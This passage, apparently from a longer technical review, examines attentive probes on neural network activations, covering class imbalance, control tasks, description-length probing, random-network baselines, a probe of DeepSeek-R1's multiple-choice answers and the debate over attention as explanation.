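The imbalance may have hurt attentive probes because of how they were trained. Tyagi and Heimersheim describe giving the rare class more weight in the loss for their linear and sparse autoencoder probes, but not for their attentive probes. Without this weighting, a probe that always predicts the base rate has a loss of only 0.005 when there is one positive among 1,751 examples. The early-stopping rule listed for attentive probes also has a threshold of 0.005, so training could end before the probe had learned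 anything from that one positive.

A learned query also has more ways to overfit. When the only positive example is a 300-token spam email, the query can separate the classes by selecting any token that is unusual among the negatives, such as a name or odd formatting, whereas a difference of means cannot select individual tokens. McKenzie and colleagues found a similar pattern with balanced classes. The mean probe was the strongest on small training sets, and the attentive and softmax probes needed more data to overtake it.

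Synthetic examples can partly make up for the shortage. Tyagi and Heimersheim had a language model write enough new spam to double the number of positives, which raised AUROC by an average of 0.026 for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the real examples did. At ten or twenty times the original number, performance fell, probably because the probes learned the style of the synthetic emails.

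Having few positive examples also makes it harder to choose between pooling rules. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept no validation set for their main results because holding out positives would have left fewer for training the probe. With three positives, someone could train on two and hold out one, but a single example is very weak evidence of whether the mean, the last token or a learned query will work best.

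## Whether the probe reads the answer or computes it

When an attentive probe succeeds where a linear one fails, the evidence in the network may be spread over several tokens, or the probe may have computed part of the answer itself. The difference matters to someone who wants to know what the network has computed, but not to someone using the probe as a misuse monitor, who only needs to know its error rates.

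A probe can compute the answer itself even when the network it reads is frozen. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) trains a small module to sort a frozen video encoder's activations into eight symbols, and argues that any structure in the symbols must come from the encoder because the encoder is frozen. Freezing stops the encoder from adapting to the probe, but the probe can still learn, and the structure may already have been in the pixels. An attentive probe has more opportunity to learn the task than Liu's module, which trains without labels.

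### Four claims about a property

| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Present in the activations | Any probe, however large, predicts the property on new inputs |
| Linearly readable | A weighted sum of one activation predicts it |
| Readable by selection | An attentive probe predicts it from several activations |
| Used by the model | Changing the relevant part of the activations changes the model's output |

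The claim that information is present in a network's activations is very weak. An encrypted letter contains its message, but only someone with the key can read it. Linear readability at a single token is a much stronger claim about a transformer, because the evidence usually starts out in other tokens and the network must have moved it there. With readability by selection, the probe gathers the evidence. This is also partly true of a linear probe on the mean, since the mean includes every token.

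None of these three claims implies that the model uses the property. A network can compute something and then ignore it.

### A telltale word

Suppose the label is whether a children's story is about dinosaurs, and the word "dinosaur" appears in all the dinosaur stories and no others. Train an attentive probe on the raw word embeddings, the fixed vectors that the network looks up before its first layer runs. If the query score is 10 for "dinosaur" and 0 for every other word, one mention in a 200-word story gets

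22,026 / (22,026 + 199) ≈ 99%

of the weight. With a value score of 5 for "dinosaur" and −5 for everything else, the output is 4.91 for this story and −5 for a story without the word. The probe makes no mistakes, and the network has computed nothing.

A query can pick out one word even if the embeddings are untrained, because random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly at right angles to one another. A linear probe on the last token would fail here, because a raw embedding identifies only its own word.

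An attentive probe without a position bias can't detect word order from raw embeddings, so it gives the same output for "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". If it can tell these apart at a later layer, the network must have supplied the information about order.

A more elaborate probe, such as the one in the Gemini study with a small network under its queries, can compute more of the answer itself. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) probes addition-trained models at the equals sign and finds slightly more signal with a 64-unit hidden layer than with a linear probe. The extra signal disappears at the next layer, and the paper concludes that the probe was partly doing the addition itself. That seems likely, although a model could also hold a result in nonlinear form for one layer and then discard it.

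### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. They give every distinct word a random part-of-speech tag, so "run" might always be tagged as an adverb. Because each word keeps its tag in new sentences, a probe that has memorised the tags will do well on test data. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

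The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo, an older language model.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Grammatical links, attention-like | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 on arbitrary ones. A small gain over a linear probe may therefore come from memorising and provide no new information about ELMo.

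The probe in the last row finds the word that each word depends on, using a softmax over the whole sentence, much as attention does. In its control task, each distinct word always points to itself, to the first word or to the last word. The probe learned these arbitrary rules almost as well as it learned grammar. But this control may be easier than the one with 45 tags, because each word has only three possible rules, so the selectivities for the two tasks aren't comparable.

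Control accuracy also depends on the representation. The linear probe's control score was 71.2% on ELMo's first layer but 65.2% on its second, probably because individual words are easier to identify in the first. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74.48% on a part-of-speech control, which made it look like the least selective probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether accuracy on random labels measures the probe alone.

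A bigger limitation for attentive probes is that control tasks detect memorising but can easily miss a simple computation. The dinosaur probe memorises a single word, so a control that requires memorising thousands would make it look very selective.

A good control assigns random labels according to the shortcut a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the shuffled control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen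 2.5 7B, so they were using information beyond position.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a count of bits. Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible.

1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed.
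2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and about 0.01 bits for p = 0.99.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

A probe that learns the rule from a few examples starts saving bits almost from the start, much earlier than one that has to memorise. The variational version directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and weights that need more precision take more bits.

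On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers reached 97.5% accuracy on real tags and 91.9% on the control. The online description lengths differed much more clearly, at 96 and 515 kilobits. On the embedding layer, accuracy was higher for the control (96.3% against 93.7%), but its description was still longer (302 kilobits against 173).

For an attentive probe, this method gives a longer description length when the query takes many examples to learn. It doesn't detect a probe that relies on a telltale word such as "dinosaur", because the probe can learn to look for that word from very few stories. Showing that the network contributed something requires comparing description lengths on different representations.

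### Raw embeddings and untrained networks

The most direct control is to train the same probe on a different representation. Training it on input embeddings shows what it can do with the words alone. Training it on the activations of an untrained network shows what it can do when information is mixed between tokens at random.

Voita and Titov ran both baselines with the attention-pooling phrase probe from *What do you learn from context?* The table covers the task of identifying a phrase's role, such as the performer of an action. The untrained network kept ELMo's trained embeddings, so only the layers above them were random.

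| Representation | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 81.1% | 411 kilobits | 381 kilobits |
| Untrained first layer | 84.4% | 306 kilobits | 365 kilobits |
| Trained first layer | 91.9% | 228 kilobits | 212 kilobits |

The probe's 91.9% accuracy on ELMo is weaker evidence about the network than it seems, because the same probe gets 81.1% from embeddings. Voita and Titov stress that their two codes give consistent results, and both do rank the representations in the same order, but the amounts differ. The untrained layer provides 57% of the reduction in code length between embeddings and the trained layer under the variational code, but only 9% under the online code, so it would be unwise to use either as a precise measure of how much the network contributed.

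Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, ran a similar check on probes that read whole texts. They had a language model write two million short English stories from prompts that specified a topic, theme, style and narrative feature. They then trained small language models on the stories, and probes on about 260,000 stories to recover these labels. Each probe used a learned vector to score and weight the tokens, then passed the result to a linear classifier. Softmax pooling often concentrated on a single token, and using the raw scores as weights worked best by far.

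Probes on a re-initialised copy of the 35-million-parameter model reached about 40% of the accuracy of probes on the trained model. That is far above chance for the topic label, which has 48 possible values. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so the probes could presumably detect words like "pirate", as in the thought experiment.

When Finke and colleagues kept the trained weights but disabled attention, so that no information could move between tokens, the probes retained 50% to 80% of their accuracy. Much of the information the probes used was therefore available from individual words. The true share may be higher, because disabling attention also gives the later layers inputs unlike those in training. Finke and colleagues conclude that the trained model learned useful representations, and the gap between 40% and 100% supports this conclusion. But the accuracy on the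 trained model alone would greatly overstate how much the model had computed.

### The case for always using the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, call the choice between reading and learning a "false dichotomy". For them, a probe estimates mutual information, the number of bits by which the activations R reduce uncertainty about the label T. If H(T) is the uncertainty without the activations and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average loss in bits, then

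I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

A probe with a lower loss brings the right-hand side closer to the true value. Choosing a weaker probe because it is simpler makes the estimate worse, so anyone who accepts this goal should prefer an attentive probe whenever it predicts better.

They also object that control tasks reward probes for being bad at memorising, although knowing a language involves memorising a great many words.

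The same paper proves that the activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the text does, which makes this goal much less attractive. The reason is that two different sentences will almost never produce identical activations, so one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about language and reveal nothing about the network. The paper ends by calling for a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract, which is close to what Hewitt and Liang originally wanted.

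Its experiments compare multilingual BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. On grammatical relations in English, BERT removed 0.55 more bits of uncertainty than fastText, out of a total of 4.48. On parts of speech, BERT did better in only five of 11 languages. In theory BERT can't do worse, because its activations also identify the word, but a probe trained on limited data may not extract all the information in them.

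### A probe with the model's own limits

If unlimited probes measure the text and simple ones impose an arbitrary limit, the model's architecture could supply a less arbitrary one. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose that a probe should look exactly like the component that would use the information. Their "attentional probe" copies an attention head, with the same dimensions but newly trained matrices K and Q. The score between words i and j is

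(K r_i) · (Q r_j)

where r_i and r_j are their activations. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the probe uses these to assign a probability to every possible syntax tree for the sentence.

An English sentence carries an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. The attentional probe extracted 28.0 bits, or 90%, from BERT's seventh layer. Forcing the key and query matrices to be equal, as some earlier probes in effect did, reduced the best result to 23 bits. The probe extracted much less from an untrained BERT, so training must have made syntax available to attention.

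Pimentel and colleagues then found that none of BERT's own attention heads produced weights that closely resembled syntax trees. The work could be spread across several heads, but the 28.0 bits are only an upper limit on what one head could extract, not evidence that BERT extracts it.

This probe differs from the attentive probe with one learned query because it computes a query from every word and uses its attention weights as the answer, but the principle still applies. A head in the next layer could match a nearly constant query against earlier tokens and pass on their weighted average, and a later weighted sum could read the result. The model itself could therefore do roughly what a one-query probe does, so "readable by selection" is a claim about the model as well as the probe. This argument gets weaker with every hidden layer or extra head added to the probe.

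The opposite extreme from the strongest possible probe is a fixed random projection, which can't learn the task but also misses most of what a fitted probe would find. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (Chandrasekhar and Melnyk, 2026) applies such projections to a network's activations during training. In a network that estimates the orientation of surfaces in photographs, a curve fitted to one projection explained on average 2.8% of the variation in how hard each point would eventually be for the network. This rose to 6.4% by the end of training.

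### DeepSeek-R1's answers to multiple-choice questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used an attentive probe to find out when DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, settles on an answer. The questions came from MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question. The probe read R1's activations up to some point in the response and predicted which letter R1 would give as its final answer. The table gives the probe's accuracy at the best layer, averaged over all points in each response and then over the test questions.

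| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attentive | 87.98% |
| Linear | 31.85% |
| Attentive, trained on random labels | 28.24% |

Boppana and colleagues conclude from the random-label result that the attentive probe reads out information rather than doing extra computation. This is probably right for MMLU, but the other two rows are not good evidence for it.

The linear probe read only the latest token, without pooling earlier ones. Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, describes the baseline as "single-token linear probes". The same weights had to extract the answer from every token, even a comma. The low score shows that R1's answer isn't stored in a fixed linear form at every token. A learned query may still be unnecessary, because a linear probe on the mean of all the tokens so far might also have done well.

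The linear probe also used training settings chosen for the attentive probe, whose accuracy ranged from 25% to 88% across the nine settings tried. The right single token can be enough. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* reports that linear probes on the last token before the reasoning starts predict the final answers of instruction-tuned models with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks.

The random-label row has a more basic problem, which is that it can't distinguish reading from computing. If the experimenter draws a separate random label for each question, the training data can't help predict the labels of new questions. Every probe will score at about chance, and so would a second copy of R1 trained in the probe's place. The paper puts chance at 28%, almost exactly the result. This control might still catch a mistake such as duplicate questions in the training and test sets.

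*What are They Thinking?* (2026) uses the same weak control. It trains probes on randomised labels, tests them on the real ones, and takes a drop in accuracy as evidence of a meaningful link between activations and labels. A probe that computed the answer itself would show the same drop. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes control tasks as random labels assigned to inputs, without mentioning that Hewitt and Liang's version is learnable because words recur. For MMLU, one could give each of the 57 subjects a random letter. A probe could then learn to recognise subjects and apply each subject's letter to new questions, and its score would show how much it can learn without R1's answers.

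Other results in the paper are better evidence that the probe reads the answer. The same kind of probe failed on R1's early layers and succeeded from about layer 20 to layer 60. The early layers contain the same words, so a probe that worked out answers from the words should have succeeded there too. In some smaller models, probes failed at most layers, apparently because training was unstable, but instability wouldn't explain such a sharp change at one depth in R1. The result is less clear for GPT-OSS, the other large model in the study, because probes had some success on its first few layers.

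The probe could also hardly contain the facts needed for 57 subjects, because it has one query and a value vector for each answer letter, and it can't compare tokens with each other. On MMLU its accuracy was high from the start of the reasoning, when a language model that read only the text couldn't yet predict R1's answer. This suggests the probe wasn't just copying an answer that R1 had already written down. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues also compare linear and attentive probes with language models that read only the written reasoning.

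On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the R1 probe reached 67.77% accuracy without retraining. The text-only reader improved at about the same rate as the probe on these questions, so the probe may have got much of its accuracy from conclusions R1 had already written.

Whether R1 uses the early answer is a separate question. Boppana and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning and made R1 answer immediately, and on MMLU its early answers usually matched its final ones. R1 can therefore use the information when made to answer early. Showing that the information normally determines the final choice would require changing the activations and letting the reasoning continue. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* reports such an experiment on other models, in which pushing activations along the probe's direction flipped more than half of the answers. This still isn't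 conclusive, because a strong enough push may create a preference the model didn't have.

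## What a learned query reveals about what the probe looks for

Suppose an attentive probe predicts people's occupations from short biographies and gives most of its attention weight to "she" and "he". The weights establish only that the probe attends to these pronouns. We would need more evidence to claim that its query vector encodes gender, meaning that it points in a direction that separates gendered words from other words. We would also need more evidence for the bolder claim that the probe infers occupation from gender, because men and women are unevenly spread across occupations in the data.

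### Attention maps on images

An image probe's attention weights form a heatmap over the patches. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* mapped the attention of the eight queries in an EP probe on MAE ViT-B and found that different queries attended to different parts of an animal, such as the beak, tail or feet. Each query tended to attend to the same part across images.

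The paper describes such maps with three measures. Localisation is the share of a head's attention weight that falls inside the labelled box around the object. Entropy, used earlier for class probabilities, here measures how evenly a head spreads its weight over the N patches, with a maximum of ln N. Complementarity measures how much the heads differ. It is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the heads' weight vectors, taken over all pairs of heads.

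Suppose an image has four patches and the object covers the first two. A head with weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has a localisation of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.94, whereas uniform weights would give 0.5 and 1.39. If another head has weights (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), the cosine similarity between the two heads is 0.31 and their complementarity is 0.69.

Psomas and colleagues estimated how much each head contributes by replacing its attention weights with uniform ones and recording the drop in ImageNet accuracy. Accuracy dropped more when they did this to heads whose attention was sharper and fell on the object, both in EP and in other attentive probes. They conclude that EP recognises objects by attending to them and doesn't rely on background cues, such as water in a photograph of a fish.

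Part of this correlation follows from the test. Replacing nearly uniform weights with uniform ones changes almost nothing, so accuracy can't drop much for a head with high entropy. A better test would keep the weights equally sharp but put them in the wrong places, for example by shuffling them between patches. If accuracy fell much further for heads that had attended to the object than for other heads, location would clearly matter.

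Across encoders, better localisation also doesn't always come with higher accuracy. Psomas and colleagues averaged EP's attention maps, used them to locate the object and scored the match with the labelled box. EP scored 58.5 on average over seven encoders, compared with 48.7 for the encoders' own [CLS] attention. On SigLIP, EP had the lowest localisation score of the seven, 44.2, but the highest classification accuracy, 86.1%. On the smallest MAE encoder, it scored 58.5 with an accuracy of 64.6%. A probe can therefore classify very well while attending largely outside the object. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a similar mismatch inside vision transformers, where attention that locates objects well may still be a poor guide to which patches matter for the task.

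EP's complementarity on MAE ViT-B was 0.65, while the encoder's own heads reached at most 0.37 in any of its 12 blocks. Some of EP's queries still overlap heavily, with a cosine similarity of 0.78 for the most similar pair. Adding a penalty for similar attention maps made EP learn faster but left its final accuracy essentially unchanged. High complementarity doesn't prove that heads read different information. Two heads could attend to different patches of a bird that carry the same evidence about its species.

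### Gendered words in biographies

EleutherAI measured the entropy of the attention weights in its language-model probes as a fraction of the entropy of uniform weights, to make texts of different lengths comparable. This fraction generally rose as the number of heads increased from one to two to eight, and it varied a lot between datasets.

This doesn't necessarily mean every head in a larger probe attends more broadly. EleutherAI starts all queries at zero, so any head that training barely changes will still attend almost uniformly and raise the average. If one of eight heads has a fraction of 0.3 and the others stay at 1, the average is 0.91, even though that one head is highly selective.

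EleutherAI also looked at the texts that most strongly activated its single-head probes. On *Bias in Bios*, a collection of short biographies labelled with occupation and gender, the probe attended to gender-related words. EleutherAI doesn't state which label the probe predicted. The simpler possibility is that it predicted gender, in which case those words are the evidence it should use. If it predicted occupation, it could have been using gender as a shortcut.

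Even if the label was occupation, attention to "she" wouldn't show how much the probe depends on gender. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) measured this dependence directly for classifiers that distinguish surgeons from other physicians in the same biographies. More than 80% of the surgeons were men. Anonymising the pronouns reduced accuracy from 96.4% to 93.8%. The classifiers made substantially more errors without the pronouns, but still classified most biographies correctly. Other clues to gender, such as "husband", may have remained in the text.

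*Bias in Bios* (2019), which introduced the dataset, reports that a classifier trained on biographies without gender indicators attended to "she" at test time even more than one trained on biographies that included them. The first classifier had not been trained on the word, but its word embeddings placed "she" near words it had been trained on. Heavy attention to a word therefore doesn't show that the probe learned to use that word from the training data.

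### Attention over layers

A query can also weight different layers. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026) took two vectors from each layer of a vision transformer, the [CLS] activation and the mean over patches (24 vectors for a 12-layer encoder), and pooled them with a multi-head attention probe. *Revealing Task-Dependent Layer Relevance via Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion* calls the method attentive layer fusion and presents it as a tool for finding which layers matter for a task.

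The table shows the average gain in accuracy over a linear probe on the last layer's [CLS] activation, for nine encoders and 20 datasets. Accuracy here gives every class equal weight.

| Probe | What it reads | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | [CLS] and mean, last layer | 1.3 |
| Attentive | [CLS] and mean, last layer | 1.8 |
| Linear | [CLS] and mean, all layers | 3.8 |
| Attentive | All tokens, last layer | 5.3 |
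| Attentive | [CLS] and mean, all layers | 5.5 |

Most of the gain came from access to more layers, since a plain linear probe on all layers already gained 3.8 points. A quarter of layer fusion's total gain came from a single dataset of photographed house numbers, where accuracy rose by 27 points.

The results of Ciernik and colleagues support the claim that the last layer's [CLS] activation often lacks the information a task needs. They conclude more broadly that this information is spread over the network instead of sitting in the last layers. But reading all the last layer's tokens worked almost as well on average as reading two summaries of every layer, and it worked better on house numbers (30 points) and traffic signs (18 points against 13). Intermediate layers had a clearer advantage on scans for diabetic eye disease, where the summaries of every layer gained 6.9 points and the last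 layer's tokens only 1.9.

The attention weights differed between tasks in a plausible way. For everyday photographs and pets, the probe mostly read the last layers. For satellite images and facial expressions, it gave more weight to the patch means of intermediate layers. But these weights are averaged over heads and images, so they can't show whether the probe weights layers differently for different images. A high weight on one layer also doesn't mean that the others lack the information, because each block adds to the output of the block before it and neighbouring layers share much of their content. Retraining the probe without that layer would test whether the others contain the information too.

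The map also depends on which vectors the experimenter gives the probe. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) fitted more than 144,000 linear probes to the outputs of eight components inside each transformer block. For vision models, the hidden activation of the feedforward network was the best choice in 64.8% of combinations of model and dataset, more often than any other component. The block's final output, which most probes read, was best in 5.9%.

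Probing that hidden activation in the last layer recovered 42% of the gain available from the best layer and component. Probing the best layer for the usual component recovered 32%. The hidden activation is generally wider, so its probes have more parameters, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a map over layers could look quite different if the probe read another component.

### Weight and contribution

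A probe can attend strongly to a token without relying on it if the token's value score is small. Each token contributes its weight times its value score, so a token with a weight of 0.9 and a value score of 0 adds nothing. Tokens with low weights can also matter collectively. In the earlier example with 999 background tokens and one informative token, the informative token has 20 times the weight of any other, but the background tokens together determine the answer. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) likewise warns that patches with low attention can contribute substantially to a prediction.

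*DTFD-MIL* (2022) shows the difference on microscope slides of tissue. Maps of attention weights always had strongly highlighted regions, even on slides without a tumour. Maps that included the classifier's output mostly showed those regions as healthy. The attention maps cannot avoid these false alarms, because the weights must sum to one on every slide. *DTFD-MIL* also rescaled the weights so that the highest on each slide became 1, which guarantees a bright spot even when the weights are almost equal.

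A token's contribution still differs from the effect of removing it. If token i leaves the pool, the remaining weights grow to fill the gap, and the output changes by

−(a_i / (1 − a_i)) × (v · x_i − A)

where A is the weighted average before removal. In the original four-token example, the informative token contributes 0.87 × 3 = 2.61, but removing it lowers the output by 3.48, from 2.48 to −1. If two tokens each have a weight of 0.5 and a value score of 3, removing either one changes nothing, since the other is enough. Removing tokens one at a time can therefore make redundant evidence look irrelevant.

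*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes experiments that removed words until the classifier's decision changed. Ranking words by attention weight combined with its gradient predicted their importance better than ranking by attention weight alone. In the one-query probe, the gradient of the output with respect to the attention weight a_j, with the other weights held fixed, is the token's value score. The product of weight and gradient is therefore the token's contribution, so an accurate map requires no extra computation.

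### What an activation contains

Even a large contribution from the activation at "she" doesn't show that the probe relied on the word itself. After several layers of attention, that activation may also contain information about the person's training and workplace from earlier in the biography. The same problem affects the fish example, because patches on the fish can contain information about the surrounding water. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that information from different tokens mixes heavily inside a transformer, although most tokens can still be identified from their activations, less reliably in later layers.

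Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, provide evidence that attention maps are less reliable when the encoder mixes information across words. They trained text classifiers in which a recurrent network read the whole text and an attention layer pooled its activations. They compared the attention weights with the gradient for each word, which measures how much the output responds to a small change in that word. Replacing the recurrent network with an encoder that processed each word separately raised the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) from 0.37 to about 0.65 on movie reviews, and from about 0.1 to 0.65 on newsgroup posts.

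A probe on a large transformer is closer to the recurrent case, and its attention map is probably even harder to interpret, because it reads activations after many rounds of mixing. Attention weights at the embedding layer correspond to words, but by layer 30 they correspond to positions where the network has stored information that may have come from other positions.

### Many queries with the same attention weights

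The claim that a query encodes a direction faces a more basic problem, which is that the query isn't unique. Let r be any vector whose dot product with every token is the same number c. Adding r to q gives

(q + r) · x_j = q · x_j + c

e^(q · x_j + c) / Σ_k e^(q · x_k + c) = e^(q · x_j) / Σ_k e^(q · x_k)

The constant cancels in the softmax, so neither the attention weights nor the output change.

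Suppose the third entry of every activation is 1. The queries (3, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 10) then produce identical weights on every input, but their cosine similarity is only 0.29. For a single 100-token prompt to a model with 4,096-entry activations, q can change in at least 3,997 independent directions without affecting the weights. A large, varied dataset eliminates most or all of these directions. But changing q along directions in which the tokens barely differ still has almost no effect on the weights, and those changes could matter on new data where the tokens do differ.

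Training partly resolves the ambiguity. Each gradient step changes q by a weighted sum of activations, and the weights sum to zero within each input, so the components along r cancel and plain gradient descent never moves q in that direction. A query initialized at zero therefore never gains a component along r, but a randomly initialized query keeps its arbitrary initial component unless weight decay removes it. AdamW can move q along r because it rescales each entry of the gradient separately.

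Attention weights can also be ambiguous. *On Identifiability in Transformers* proves that when a text has more tokens than an attention head has dimensions, infinitely many sets of weights give the same output. A yes-or-no probe is an extreme case because each token's value score is a single number. In the four-token example, any weights that give 0.87 to the fourth token produce 2.48, however they divide the rest. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the proof ignores how a model generates its weights, and that this process rules out many of the alternatives. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output.

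### Finding out what direction a query encodes

A query vector is a list of thousands of numbers, so people can't inspect it the way they can ProbeGen's query images. One way to interpret it is to find the words in the model's vocabulary that match it best. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) tried this with the weights of a linear probe and found no meaningful words at any layer. At layer 11, for example, the best matches included "accommodating", "_logic" and "imaginative". A query vector may be no easier to interpret this way.

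A comparison designed around a specific property is more promising. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) study attention heads inside transformers, where queries change from token to token. They compare query-key pairs that match on one property with pairs that don't, holding everything else constant, and find the directions that account for the difference. In a small trained model with known properties, swapping two tokens' coordinates along those directions moved all the attention from one token to the other. Swapping coordinates along random directions had a much smaller effect.

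A probe's query is constant, which makes the calculation simpler. One can take the mean activation of tokens with the property, subtract the mean of otherwise similar tokens without it, and take the dot product of this difference with q. If the result is 3, the property multiplies a token's attention weight by about 20 relative to the others. Adding a vector r to q doesn't change this result if r has the same dot product with all these tokens' activations.

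The method can test only properties the experimenter thinks of. Lee and colleagues also found that when a head had too few dimensions for all the properties it needed, it encoded them in overlapping directions, so a query that appears to encode gender might partly encode something else.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace also tested whether different attention weights would change a classifier's output. For one negative film review, randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the predicted probability by only 0.006, even though the highest weight was on "waste", a plausible explanation for the prediction. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01. For many texts, the difference was almost the maximum possible.

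"Attention is not Explanation" concludes that attention weights generally don't explain predictions. One likely reason is that the recurrent network had already spread the information behind its prediction across the representations of most words. If every token has a value score of 3, any weighted average is also 3. The main exception supports this interpretation. Changing the weights did change the output on hospital notes from patients with diabetes, where a few specific words indicate the diagnosis.

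Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations with gradients but object to the search for alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text without requiring that any attention layer could produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention offers one explanation among possible others, so finding another doesn't make it false.

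"Attention is not not Explanation" first tests whether attention is needed by fixing the weights to be uniform. On two news datasets, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by less than 0.01, so these datasets can't settle whether attention explains a model's predictions. On diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Training a mean-pooled linear probe is the equivalent check for an attentive probe. If the two probes perform equally well, the attention map is a poor guide to what makes the prediction possible.

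Next, they trained a complete model to copy the original's outputs while attending to different words. This test is more relevant to probes, because a single query must produce the weights for every input. On film reviews, the imitation had an F1 score of 0.906, and its outputs differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average. Its attention differed by 0.405, out of a maximum of 0.69. The alternative weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found, but they still supported a substantially different explanation of the same predictions.

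Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave various weights to a simpler classifier that scores each word without any context. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
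| Imitation model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped another classifier, but the imitation's mostly did not. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that trained attention captures something real about which words matter. That seems right, but the recurrent model had processed the whole text, so its weights could also convey its prediction. In a review containing both "waste" and "brilliant", it could select "waste" if it classified the review as negative and "brilliant" if it classified it as positive.

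Both papers have a point, but they use different standards. Jain and Wallace want the weights to identify what produced the output, which an attention map alone doesn't do. Wiegreffe and Pinter show that the weights are often far from arbitrary, which is enough to make them a good source of hypotheses.

### Testing a hypothesis about a query

The hypothesis is that the occupation probe infers occupation from gender. The simplest test is to remove the gendered words, which can be done in several ways. Dropping their activations from the pool shows whether the probe relies on them, although other tokens may still carry the person's gender. Deleting the words and rerunning the frozen network also removes the information they passed to other tokens. Retraining the probe on the edited texts shows whether a probe can predict occupation without those words, but not what the original probe used.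 In each case, removing the same number of random words gives a baseline.

Counterfactual inputs are more precise because the text stays natural. One can replace "she" with "he" throughout a biography and change only the name to match. If the score for "surgeon" rises, the prediction depends on gender. To test whether the attended pronoun is responsible, one can then transfer only its activation from the edited text to the original pool. If the score hardly changes, the network had already spread the gender information to other tokens. If the full edit has no effect even though the probe attends heavily to pronouns, the probe is probably reading something else stored at those tokens.

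Agreement across random seeds is a separate requirement, because two equally good probes can attend to opposite tokens, as in the earlier example with activations 1 and −1. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight copies of each classifier and found that attention was surprisingly stable on short film reviews but varied widely on hospital notes from patients without diabetes. A comparison of probes should use their attention weights and contributions rather than the queries themselves, because different queries can behave identically. If the probes have several heads, the comparison also has to match the heads, because their order is arbitrary.

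These tests concern only the probe. Finding out whether the frozen model uses the same information requires intervening inside the model, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting language models, also advises. *Value zeroing*, a method from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), sets one token's value vector to zero in a layer and measures how much the other tokens' activations change. It doesn't change the queries or keys, so the attention pattern in that layer stays the same. Applied to "she", it would show how far the pronoun's information spreads before the probe reads it.

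One could test the model's own behaviour by asking it for the person's occupation and changing the gender component of its activations while it answers. An equally large change in a random direction would serve as the control. The gender component should come from pairs of texts that differ only in gender, not from q, because q determines where the probe reads and the model may have no attention head that uses a similar query.
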